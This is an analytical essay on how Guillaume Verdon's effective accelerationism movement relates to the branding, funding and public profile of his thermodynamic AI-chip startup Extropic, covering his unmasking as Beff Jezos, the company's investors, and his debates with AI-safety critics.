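# How effective accelerationism shapes Extropic's brand, hiring and public profile

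## An anonymous movement and a secret company, 2021 to November 2023

Extropic is a Boston startup that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Its founder and chief executive, the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, also co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose members believe that technological growth, including AI, is good and should go faster. The company and the movement both date from 2022. Verdon wrote for the movement as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, from the Twitter (now X) account @BasedBeffJezos, and hid his authorship until Forbes named him in December 2023.

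Verdon is the main source for these early years. Later that December, he talked with the podcaster Lex Fridman for almost three hours, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* covers the beginnings of both projects. Because he spoke after his identity became public and had a company to protect, the interview is better evidence of his actions than of his motives.

### From fighting noise to using it

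Verdon, who is from Montreal, began in theoretical physics, studying black holes and the early universe, before turning to quantum machine learning, the attempt to train AI models on quantum computers. At the University of Waterloo in Ontario, he and Michael Broughton, a computer science graduate, wrote software for their own research in the field. Google asked them for a prototype, which became TensorFlow Quantum, an open-source library for programs that combine quantum and conventional computing. By the library's launch in March 2020, both men worked at Google full time and Trevor McCourt, a mechanical engineering undergraduate, had joined the team, according to the University of Waterloo's *New software combines quantum and classical machine learning* (2020). McCourt later became Extropic's chief technology officer. Verdon also worked at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent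 company, Alphabet. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes him as the laboratory's quantum deep learning lead.

Verdon left quantum computing because of noise. Small disturbances can destroy the information in a quantum computer, and correcting the errors takes so many resources that he compared the field's timelines to those of nuclear fusion. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, he grew tired of fighting the noise and decided to compute with it.

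The machine he had in mind is a thermodynamic computer. In an ordinary chip, engineers switch bits at energies far above thermal noise, the random jiggling caused by heat, and that safety margin uses extra power. A thermodynamic chip runs close to the noise level. Its designers arrange the circuit so that some of its possible states have lower energy than others. Noise keeps moving the circuit from state to state, and it spends most of its time in the low-energy ones. Reading it out at intervals gives random samples from a probability distribution, which can be changed by adjusting the energies of the states. Generative AI needs such samples because a model produces text or images by picking at random from probabilities it has learned, and a conventional chip has to generate the samples by arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* compares the principle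 with protein folding, in which heat alone shakes a chain of amino acids into its stable shape.

Others pursued thermodynamic computing without tying it to an ideology. The Computing Community Consortium held a conference on it in 2019, and in 2022 another group of Google alumni started a rival firm, Normal Computing. The name of one founder, Antonio Martinez, also appears on the TensorFlow Quantum team. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, estimated in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that the technology would probably take decades to reach its full potential.

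### The argument from physics

Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) traces e/acc to late-night voice discussions that Verdon and a handful of others held on Twitter early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Many worked at large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble there. They thought their employers rewarded status-seekers and taught engineers to feel ashamed of their work. Jezos later recalled thinking, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." A chip startup would need to hire the same sort of people, though Verdon did not mention hiring when he told Fridman why he started the movement.

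He announced it in May 2022 in a tweet he has since admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members worry about AI. E/acc supporters call people who warn of an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want AI slowed "decels".

On July 10, 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the movement's manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Bayeslord is the pseudonym of Verdon's co-founder, who was still anonymous at the time of the Fridman interview. Their argument starts from the work of the physicist Jeremy England on what he calls dissipative adaptation: matter in a steady flow of energy, such as sunlight, tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Jezos and Bayeslord rest this on a result in statistical physics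 that bears the names of Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. (Crooks now works at Normal Computing, Extropic's rival.) In a simple form, it compares the probability that a system follows some path with the probability that it runs the same path backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the path releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change becomes exponentially less likely to reverse as it releases more heat.

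The two authors conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. This already stretches the formula, which compares a path with its own reversal. Ranking two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one, which the amount of heat released does not determine.

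They then extend the argument from cells to economies. In their account, life copies itself because more copies burn more free energy, and intelligence helps it find more to burn. They describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, as "a form of intelligence". They argue against regulation using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. On this argument, rules that make companies or technologies more alike would slow the adaptation of the whole system. They measure progress in energy. Followers of e/acc talk of climbing the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilization commands as much power as the sunlight reaching its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III roughly that of a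 galaxy.

The claims so far describe what tends to happen. Jezos and Bayeslord turn them into an instruction when they propose to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into its bias. A reader objected in a comment below the text, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but that is no reason to let her die. To get from "growth is likely" to "growth is good", e/acc needs a further premise about value. Verdon asserted that premise on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going". Elsewhere in the conversation he supported it by arguing that growing societies cooperate more than shrinking ones, which have to decide how to divide what they have, that a bigger civilization can support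 more future people, and that consciousness is precious and must spread to survive. These are ordinary moral reasons that someone can accept without any thermodynamics, and thermodynamics doesn't help to persuade someone who rejects them.

Verdon also defended energy as the thing to measure. He said EA counts units of pleasure, which people can run up by scrolling TikTok forever, and gross domestic product depends on a currency whose value moves, whereas energy is objective and hard to game. Fridman replied that he grew skeptical whenever anyone tried to reduce human experience to an equation. Verdon answered that this one was not "stiff", because it describes a statistical spread of future states and fixes no single course. That addresses determinism, but Fridman doubted that the equation captures what matters. Verdon also compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether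 they believe in it or not. The comparison fits poorly with his own reason for starting e/acc, which depends on belief. He thought pessimism was "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in it helps to make it true, and he wanted an optimism that worked the same way. Verdon said "we invite skepticism" when Fridman added that people use stories about doing good to fool others into doing bad.

### What the creed and the chip share

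Verdon spoke of a "synergy between my two identities", because under his own name he was designing devices that harness the physics of fluctuations, and as Jezos he was applying the same physics to society. The company and the movement also share vocabulary. The manifesto describes intelligence moving to "non-biological substrates" and ranks direct work on technology for that move among the best ways to advance civilization. When Extropic emerged from secrecy in December 2023, its announcement promised "the ultimate substrate for generative AI" and invoked "out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics". Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes the announcement beside the manifesto. Both the company and the movement also use the word "variance". Verdon told Fridman that AI hardware depended on too few suppliers, Nvidia above all, and that he was trying to "explode the variance"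 of ways to build it.

Verdon's own dates suggest that e/acc did not produce the chip. He dated the idea for this type of computer to about eight years before the interview, or around 2015, long before e/acc. A physicist using the same physics in both projects would explain the shared language just as well. Success in one field would also not confirm claims in the other. For example, a chip that samples efficiently would not show that economies obey England's theory.

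E/acc and Extropic even seem to have conflicting aims on energy. Followers of e/acc measure progress by how much energy a civilization uses, while *Thermodynamic PIONEERS* says Extropic was founded to build "the world's most energy-efficient computers". The aims are compatible if cheaper computing leads people to use much more of it. Verdon seems to expect this (he spoke of making computing dense enough to be everywhere), but physics doesn't guarantee that demand will grow that way.

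The company's name recalls an older movement. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, Tom Bell coined "extropy" and Max More defined it in 1988 as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to grow. Loosely, it is the opposite of entropy. More and the other Extropians mixed free-market economics with complexity theory and science fiction, and The Observer reported in 1995 that they had their own T-shirts, handshake and upbeat new names (More was born Max O'Connor). Their movement clearly resembles e/acc. When Fridman brought up the company's name, Verdon confirmed it but did not explain it. On that evidence, its derivation from "extropy" can easily be inferred from the word, but he did not state it.

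### Memes as camouflage

A text on dissipative adaptation is unlikely to go viral, but Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early posts were "purposefully camouflaged". Readers could not tell whether he was serious, and people who cared about their standing did not want to be seen arguing with a joke. He said it is "very hard to argue with a cartoon frog" and take yourself seriously. The movement grew quickly while its posts were camouflaged in this way.

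He and his collaborators made posts designed to spread, which he called "high memetic fitness packets of information", each containing a piece of the doctrine. They tailored these posts to feeds that reward polarization. He said the movement was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two camps could later talk and find an optimum. There was no organization to join. He encouraged "forks", a programmers' word for copies that develop independently, partly because a movement with many variants is "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

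It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the method, because the argument about AI was getting louder anyway after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and an open letter called for a pause in AI development in March 2023. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, attributed the growth to fashion, saying that people in tech go through ideologies like seasonal clothes and that e/acc came after EA. The New Atlantis counted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among those who took notice, and some admirers added "e/acc" to their display names.

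In a Twitter discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes told the founders, "You are freaking people out", and warned that the panic would lead to calls for regulation. Bayeslord insisted in a post that e/acc welcomed work on aligning AI with human welfare, but in the same post hoped for the defeat of the "apocalyptoids".

### A founder without a company

All this was memetic marketing, which is promotion through jokes and slogans made for copying. In these years it promoted the movement rather than Extropic, which was secret. Verdon had quit his job, moved back in with his parents, sold his car, spent about $100,000 on graphics processors and started building. He told Fridman this as the story of how e/acc began "in a basement", though it plainly describes a startup. Asparouhova tells nearly the same story about Jezos, with a personal loan to start a company. If he told it while still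 anonymous, as her use of the pseudonym suggests, his followers knew Jezos as a founder who had staked his own money on AI, but did not know which company was his.

By his account, he had not publicly linked his real name to either Extropic or Jezos. He attributed his secrecy about the company to a habit from Alphabet's X, where staff could not discuss their work even with other Google employees. A popular Jezos post could make readers more interested in AI hardware or startups in general, but it could not openly direct them to Extropic. Any help the persona gave the company before December 2023 would have had to come through people who privately knew about both. The account had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes reporters began to work out the connections.

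## The unmasking, the seed round and the investors, December 2023

Verdon learned from Extropic's investors that Forbes was about to name him. As he told it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a reporter first got in touch on a Thursday, apparently November 30, 2023, with only part of the story. Forbes staff then pooled their notes and also contacted his investors, who warned him, "They've figured out everything. What are you going to do?" He found this "pretty scary", because investors are the closest thing a startup founder has to a boss.

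The reporters identified Verdon by comparing recordings of his talks with Jezos's voice in live audio discussions on X. Verdon said they also went through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and looked at his private Facebook account. Forbes published the story, by Emily Baker-White, on the night of Friday, December 1, according to *Thot Police* (2023), a furious reply that Pirate Wires published the next day. Verdon said he admitted to being Jezos because the reporters "had me cornered" and because he wanted to get ahead of the story for the company's sake.

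### A company announced in a hurry

On Monday, December 4, Extropic introduced itself and its leaders and announced a $14.1 million seed round, a startup's first major fundraising. Verdon told Fridman that the company had not planned to announce that week and that "we got our hand forced".

That explains the date of the announcement, but Forbes had nothing to do with the investment itself. At least some of the investors had committed before the article, since reporters were able to call them. The announcement also looks hurried. BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* called the December 4 post "cryptic" and light on technical detail. A conventional press release followed eight days later, but the company did not publish a technical overview, its "Litepaper", until March 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting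 processors* treated the Litepaper as the company's real debut.

The post used the movement's language. Extropic (2023), headlined "Extropic assembles itself from the future", opened with an "incoming transmission" and presented the fundraising as a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". Speaking with Fridman, Verdon used "techno-capital machine" for the combined system of people, technology and money that e/acc wants to speed up. In *The Automation Race*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose connected e/acc with the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote of a coming "techno-capital singularity". Another line in the post, "Timelines have been accelerated", could refer to AI or to what had happened to Verdon over the preceding weekend.

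Yet the post never mentions Jezos or e/acc. Its biography of Verdon covers quantum computing, Waterloo and Google. Jezos's followers would have recognized the vocabulary, which other readers would have taken for odd startup marketing. The press release of December 12 opened in ordinary corporate prose, calling Extropic "a pioneering force" in its field. Trade reporters could cover the company without mentioning the movement, as DatacenterDynamics did when it reported the funding, the founders' time at Google and the energy savings they promised.

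### The argument over naming him

Verdon said he had stayed anonymous mainly so that readers would judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record. He had also enjoyed building a following from zero, which he compared to restarting a video game with the skills from the first playthrough. He thought that watching what he said under his own name had narrowed what he allowed himself to think. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he added that he was still at Google when he opened the account, and that he picked a pun on Jeff Bezos's name so that people would look for its author at Amazon.

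Verdon also had a political argument. As Jezos, he accused the leading AI companies of using fear of AI to obtain rules that would keep out competitors, and he believed that their executives cared what his community thought. He told Fridman that now that they knew his name, they knew "where to apply pressure", but he gave no example of anyone having done so.

Forbes told Verdon that his identity was a matter of public interest. He thought this was because he had just reached 50,000 followers, and asked where the line was. Pirate Wires, which had obtained some of Baker-White's emails, reported that she had settled the question with her editors. It said Verdon had little influence and argued that the real targets were Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen, the powerful men who admired him.

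Jezos had a lot of influence for someone whom nobody could question by name, and it depended more on who was listening than on his follower count. In October 2023 Andreessen had listed Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joked in reply to a Jezos tweet, "you cannot out-accelerate me". In November hundreds of people had filled a three-story San Francisco nightclub for what Roose described as e/acc's coming-out party. Roose also wrote that officials in Washington were warning about the movement's growing influence.

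The arguments about anonymity were familiar by then. The Ethics Centre's *Behind the veil* accepts that anonymity lets people judge an opinion on its merits, much as Verdon said, but adds that it can help speakers escape accountability. Journalists had argued over the same issue in February 2022, after a reporter identified the founders of Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital art sold as crypto tokens. The Next Web quoted the journalist Jeff Bercovici, who argued that the founders were powerful because they were rich. That reasoning is harder to apply to Verdon, who had sold his car to start his company.

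His commercial interest is a better reason for naming him. As Jezos, Verdon campaigned against AI regulation and the dominance of a few large firms while raising money to compete with the dominant chipmaker. His followers could not tell what his startup made or who funded it, so they could not judge how far his politics suited his business. Naming him fixed that, but it was a drastic remedy, since he could have disclosed a stake in an AI chip company while staying anonymous.

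The blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent opponent of e/acc, defended Jezos. Alexander's own identity had been exposed against his wishes, and he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that "doxxing", or publishing someone's private identity, was unacceptable. He blocked Baker-White on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year and swore never to give its journalists an interview. Roose thought the Forbes article took away some of e/acc's mystique without dampening its followers' enthusiasm.

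### The interviews

Verdon declined to talk to Roose, but a week after the Forbes article he appeared on a friendlier program. Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), published on December 8, featured him with Bayeslord and several technology commentators. The conversation started with the inside story of the unmasking and ran for more than 80 minutes, about five of which covered hardware and Extropic's technology.

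The biggest interview was with Fridman. They recorded it in mid-December, and he released it on December 29, soon after his interview with the real Jeff Bezos. He said the pairing was no accident. In his introduction, "identity number one" was Guillaume, the physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and launched Extropic, and "identity number two" was Beff Jezos, the creator of e/acc. Fridman said that Forbes had merged the two. The episode's title named Jezos and e/acc but left out Extropic.

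The conversation gave much more time to e/acc than to Extropic. The chapters on e/acc, its physics, its memes and the dispute over AI risk take up a little more than an hour of the 173 minutes. The chapter on Extropic lasts about eight and a half minutes, and roughly two-thirds of it covers Verdon's earlier work on TensorFlow Quantum and how he builds a team. He also brought up the company at other points, for instance when he complained about Nvidia's dominance. Another half hour on quantum computers, black holes and aliens didn't directly promote e/acc or Extropic, but it let Verdon, as a chip founder, show that he knew physics.

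When Verdon said the identities had "fully merged", he was describing his sense of himself, not the company. Fridman had asked what he had learned about the nature of identity. Verdon answered that he first thought of Jezos as a character who took his own thoughts to extremes, but that people who met him insisted, "You are Beff", and he had begun to agree even before Forbes named him. In the same exchange, he linked the persona to his work, saying he used the Jezos voice to hype himself up when he was trying to invent something. Fridman called it his "productivity Hulk", and Verdon agreed.

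News coverage of the interview focused even more on Jezos. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune article, centers on Verdon's defense of billionaires, whose wealth he had likened to votes earned by allocating capital well. It mentions Extropic once, as a "stealth AI hardware startup", almost four weeks after the company had announced itself.

Podcasts in the new year also gave Extropic little time. In *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, Adams and Hoffman (2024) spent under four minutes of about two hours on the company, near the end, after questions such as whether cancer also grows. The notes to Lonsdale's 36-minute episode mention Extropic in part of a sentence and describe e/acc as "an important movement that resonates with us". The unmasking had given Verdon large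 audiences that he would have struggled to get as the founder of a chip company without a product. These audiences heard Extropic's name, though they mostly came to hear about something else, and the episodes don't show how many listeners became interested in its chips.

### Who put up the money

The investors' names are far from enough to show that accelerationists fund Extropic, although e/acc has wealthy admirers and the company has wealthy backers.

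Steve Jang and his firm Kindred Ventures, an early investor in Uber and Coinbase, led the seed round. According to the December 4 post, seven other funds took part, along with "several others" that it did not name. The post also listed 15 angel investors and said there were many more. In December 2025 and February 2026, the company's website showed the same shorter selection of "investors & advisors". The names added since the post included RTX Ventures, the investment arm of the aerospace and defense company that owns Raytheon.

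| Backer or adviser | Seed list, December 2023 | Company page, December 2025 | Public support for e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindred Ventures (lead investor) | Yes | Yes | None documented |
| Valor Equity Partners, Buckley Ventures, HOF Capital, Julian Capital | Yes | Yes | None documented |
| Marque VC, OSS Capital, Weekend Fund | Yes | No | None documented |
| RTX Ventures, E1 Ventures | No | Yes | None documented |
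| Garry Tan (Y Combinator) | Yes | Yes | Yes: put "e/acc" in his X profile, per Mollman |
| Balaji Srinivasan (formerly Coinbase) | Yes | Yes | Only on Verdon's word, in Manifold |
| Chris Prucha (Notion) | Yes | No | Interest, reported by The New Atlantis |
| Naval Ravikant (AngelList), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Amjad Masad (Replit), Aravind Srinivas (Perplexity), Scott Belsky (Adobe) | Yes | Yes | None documented |
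| Tobias Lutke (Shopify), Arash Ferdowsi (Dropbox), Ivan Zhang (Cohere), Oliver Cameron (Voyage), Bryan Johnson, Packy McCormick, Farbood Nivi | Yes | No | None documented |
| Ari Emanuel (Endeavor), Logan Kilpatrick (Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | None documented |

Tan is the only backer clearly known to have publicly identified with e/acc. The evidence for Prucha is weaker. Asparouhova named him among the technology figures whose attention the movement had caught and wrote that "some" of them added the label to their profiles, without saying which. The evidence for Srinivasan is Verdon's recollection in 2026 that Srinivasan, Tan and Andreessen had come to "espouse" e/acc. Verdon has an obvious interest in claiming famous converts, but he was right about Tan and Andreessen.

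Investors marked "none documented" may still sympathize with e/acc privately, and several may well share its optimism about technology. They could also have invested for ordinary reasons. Gomez, Zhang, Masad and Srinivas all ran AI companies, which would benefit from cheaper computing regardless of anyone's views on e/acc. The amounts invested by Kindred, the other funds and each angel are undisclosed, so it is impossible to work out how much of the $14.1 million came from e/acc supporters. Tan has not cited the movement as a reason for his investment either.

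The later list is a selection, so an investor missing from it hasn't necessarily sold their stake. It also mixes investors with advisers, so Emanuel and Kilpatrick may have given the company money, advice or both.

Andreessen is an admirer of the movement but not a known backer of Extropic. He joined the founders in a live Twitter discussion in early 2023, which an attendee wrote up as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) ("pmarca" is his username). He also put "e/acc" in his profile and named Jezos a patron saint in his manifesto. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was still promoting Verdon in April 2026, when it posted a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin. But neither Andreessen nor the firm is on either of Extropic's lists of backers. An unannounced stake is possible, though a startup that named 15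 angels would have had little reason to hide its most famous one. Lonsdale, another investor who praised the movement, is also missing from both lists.

Investors have also funded thermodynamic chips without e/acc. Extropic's rival Normal Computing had raised more than $85 million by March 2026, according to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026). Samsung's Catalyst Fund led Normal's latest round of $50 million. Other backers included the memory maker Micron's investment arm and a fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Those sums cover several years and a chip that Normal had already built, so they aren't directly comparable with Extropic's seed round, but they show that the technology can attract money on its own.

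### What the investors knew

Jang, Tan and the other named backers have not made clear publicly whether they knew when they invested that Verdon was Jezos, and Verdon has not said whether he told them.

The warning Verdon received, "They've figured out everything", is the closest thing to evidence, because it sounds like it came from people who already knew there was something to figure out. But the reporters had just called them and might have told them, and the wording is Verdon's recollection. He also said that nothing "publicly" linked his company and his real name, which leaves open what he said in private. Mollman wrote that "few" had known Verdon was Jezos, but didn't say who they were.

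If Tan knew that Verdon was Jezos, admiration for Jezos may have encouraged him to back Verdon. If he didn't, he supported the same man twice without realizing it, probably because both projects appealed to the same taste.

Deep Tech Week's conference speaker biography, *Gil Verdon*, credits Verdon with using his "viral persona to attract talent and hype, raising $14.1M in seed funding". But the publicity that followed the Forbes article came too late to have won over the investors Forbes had called before publishing it. Investors who joined after December 2023 almost certainly knew of the connection between Verdon and the persona. RTX Ventures and E1 Ventures may be among them, since they appear only on the later list, although either could have been an unnamed participant in the seed round. If RTX Ventures did invest later, the persona did not put off the investment arm of a large defense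 contractor.

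## Debates with AI-safety figures and the critics' case, 2024 to 2026

Most of the hosts who interviewed Verdon in the weeks after Forbes named him let him explain himself. His next major appearance was a debate with a determined opponent, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI-safety company Conjecture and warns that powerful technology could wipe out humanity. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released it on February 3, 2024, as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). The debate lasts about three hours, and the moderator hardly intervened. The two men spent less time on AI than the title suggests. The chapter labeled "AI discussion" starts after an hour and lasts five minutes, compared with 36 minutes for institutions and regulation, and no chapter is about Extropic.

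### Should anything be off limits?

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon took a long time to answer but eventually agreed that some might have to be, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes on the forum LessWrong. Leahy then asked whether someone who found a way to trigger "false vacuum" collapse should hide it. Physicists have speculated that empty space is stable for now but could collapse into a lower-energy state, destroying everything the collapse reaches. Verdon responded by raising the possibility of dangerous aliens, presumably meaning that a civilization that holds back its technology might be unable to defend itself.

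The viewer begged them to talk about the actual topic. A commenter replied that this was the topic, and compared it to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which inventing things is like drawing marbles from an urn. Most marbles are harmless, but a black one destroys the civilization that draws it. Leahy used dice for his comparison, saying that if you keep rolling and never remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death".

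If a civilization's chance of a fatal accident is p each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. At 1% a year, that is about 37% for one century and less than 1% for five. But this assumes that p stays constant. If people learn to reduce the risk fast enough, the chance of surviving indefinitely can stay well above zero. Leahy therefore also needed to show that an accelerating society wouldn't learn in time. He cited two occasions during the Cold War when, he said, a single person prevented a nuclear launch. He thought "our civilization is just not able to handle powerful technology", though he believed that people could build institutions that would.

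Another commenter argued that nobody has drawn a black marble yet and that technology has done more good than harm since the Industrial Revolution, so the pessimists must prove that such marbles exist. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if someone had drawn one, nobody would be around to discuss it.

Verdon agreed with Leahy that policy and institutions had to improve, but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come, and ended up yelling that Verdon had no plan. One viewer sided with Verdon, comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which nobody needs to solve today. A commenter preferred the example of a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a century. The right comparison depends on how much warning AI would give, because waiting is reckless unless trouble shows up while people can still stop it. Leahy and Verdon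 reached this question only near the end of their debate, then moved on to rockets and Neanderthals.

Leahy also asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. He later explained on X that such questions save time, because there is no point in arguing about whether an AI is dangerous with someone who would release it to the public even if it were. He complained that this doesn't work when the other person takes 20 minutes to answer yes or no.

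### Growth as a final value

About 40 minutes into the debate, Leahy and Verdon discussed whether growth is good in itself. Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and suggested that evolution had wired people that way. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought", since explaining where a value comes from doesn't show what people should value. The viewer thought this was just a fancy way to dismiss an opponent. A commenter who agreed with Leahy still wished he had explained the mistake to the audience.

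Later Verdon said that e/acc was about maximizing free energy, and Leahy asked whether it should therefore want the false vacuum to collapse, which would release an enormous amount of energy. One viewer called this bad faith, arguing that any goal becomes absurd when pushed far enough, and that someone who wants to stop AI could by the same logic want humanity extinct. Commenters replied persuasively that stopping AI is a means to something else, whereas Verdon had presented growth as the definition of good. One added that the fluctuation theorem in the e/acc manifesto has no exceptions for edge cases, so someone who derives his values from it can't claim any either. Another offered Verdon a better defense, pointing out that energy is "free" only if it can do work and asking how anyone would harness a collapsing vacuum. That answers the vacuum example but not the broader objection, because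 machines could capture plenty of useful energy in a world without people.

Verdon seems to have given up the strong claim when pressed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of e/acc who took detailed notes on the debate, recorded Verdon clearly admitting at least once that growth and free energy were not his only final values. The concession was sensible, but it means he can't use physics to decide what to do when growth conflicts with something else he cares about.

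In a comment on Mowshowitz's earlier post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a reader passed on a friend's view that utilitarian effective altruists, like e/acc supporters, have to accept that humanity isn't special if they want as much consciousness as possible.

### Markets and their limits

Verdon's case against central control is clearest in a live discussion on X that he joined the day after the debate came out. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he argued that the amount of control people have over a system should depend on how much they know about it. An engineer who sees the code can adjust it every few seconds, he said, while a government sees only a few crude statistics and should adjust very little. He gave the example of the US Federal Reserve, which moves the whole economy by changing one interest rate. He did not want "total zero top down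 control", but said any such control had to be "super light touch".

He expected the market to make AI safe because nobody would give a malicious AI money or processors, so it would die out, and buyers would favor friendly ones, just as people turned wolves into dogs. He thought safety research was more dangerous than the market because it deliberately searches for harmful capabilities. The wolf comparison works for faults that customers notice and can punish, but Leahy was worried about an accident that would leave no survivors to correct it.

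Leahy thought that competition needs limits and that society has to enforce them. He compared libertarians to house cats, "fully dependent on a system they neither fully understand nor appreciate". He made a related point with an example involving violence, apparently the one a LessWrong reader later called the "headshot comment". Mowshowitz took him to be describing the ordinary social contract, in which people give up violence and the state enforces the rules. Verdon told Leahy at the time that the remark was a mistake, but showed no real concern about it.

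### Three versions of Jezos

Mowshowitz thought Verdon was reasonable for parts of the debate, when he accepted trade-offs and asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. At other times, Mowshowitz thought, Verdon made much bolder claims and got carried away with physics. Verdon would describe e/acc's demands as modest, then ask for far more a few minutes later. This is a motte and bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The debaters kept using the phrase "bait and switch".

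Mowshowitz also described a third version of Jezos, who stayed away from the debate but posted constantly on X, and called him a lying troll. After the debate, Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding, invited the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to debate him next, and went back to posting memes. He also claimed that Leahy had called for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found no threat or call for others to commit violence. He faulted Leahy for using a needless example that was easy to misread, but thought Verdon's reading was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of paranoia. Verdon's mild reaction during the debate makes his later accusation hard to believe.

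Mowshowitz did not claim to know which Jezos was the real one. In 2026, Verdon described the X account to Manifold much as Mowshowitz had, though he was proud of it. He called Jezos an "instrumental character" who argued against the prevailing opinion to shift the average. He said nuanced posts took a long time to write and few people read them, whereas he could post 100 short ones a day. He offered to make the careful arguments on podcasts. The difference between the calm guest and the abrasive account was therefore at least partly deliberate. That doesn't excuse a false accusation against a named person, and followers who only read X see only the bold version of e/acc.

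Leahy drew criticism too. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer, argues that Leahy wanted an easy win, called Verdon evil and embarrassed the AI-safety movement. A commenter found Leahy "just correct about everything" and Verdon evasive, but was embarrassed by the headshot comment. Another thought Verdon had won with bad arguments because he was much better at hostile debate, and wanted the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to represent the safety side. The hosts' April follow-up, MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), includes footage from the day and a joint interview, and carries a disclaimer calling both men's views "quite extreme".

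### Later interviews and the debate with Buterin

In December 2024 Verdon appeared on a podcast of the libertarian magazine Reason. The episode, *Guillaume Verdon*, covers open-source AI, competition with China, OpenAI, the coming Trump administration and whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", modelled on the American right to bear arms. The chapter on Extropic's chip starts after more than an hour and lasts about eight minutes, followed by three on Taiwan and the American chip industry. Yet the magazine made the energy-efficient chip sound like part of a political campaign. According to its introduction, the episode would explain what Extropic was doing to make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any one corporation or government.

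Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon in March 2026, agreed with him about more than Leahy had. Buterin advocates d/acc, or "defensive" or "decentralized" acceleration, and like Verdon he fears that a few companies or governments will control AI. MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* summarizes the disagreement: Buterin wanted to build decentralized defenses, while Verdon thought faster progress in every area was the best remedy for monopoly. In a16z crypto's 98-minute *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, they spent 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and eight on whether to slow AI down. Verdon appeared as Extropic's founder and chief executive, but none of the chapter titles includes the company's name.

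Coinlive reported that Buterin thought reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but doubted that humanity could choose the slower path. Verdon went further on Manifold, saying that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", though he told the same interviewers that the world is "way more steerable than you think".

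Verdon recorded the Manifold interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, in Berkeley at Manifest, a conference that attracts many people who worry about AI. The interview was partly for a documentary, *Machine God*, and the host, the physicist Steve Hsu, shared much of Verdon's outlook. Hsu introduced him as a physicist and entrepreneur best known for founding e/acc, and did not name Extropic.

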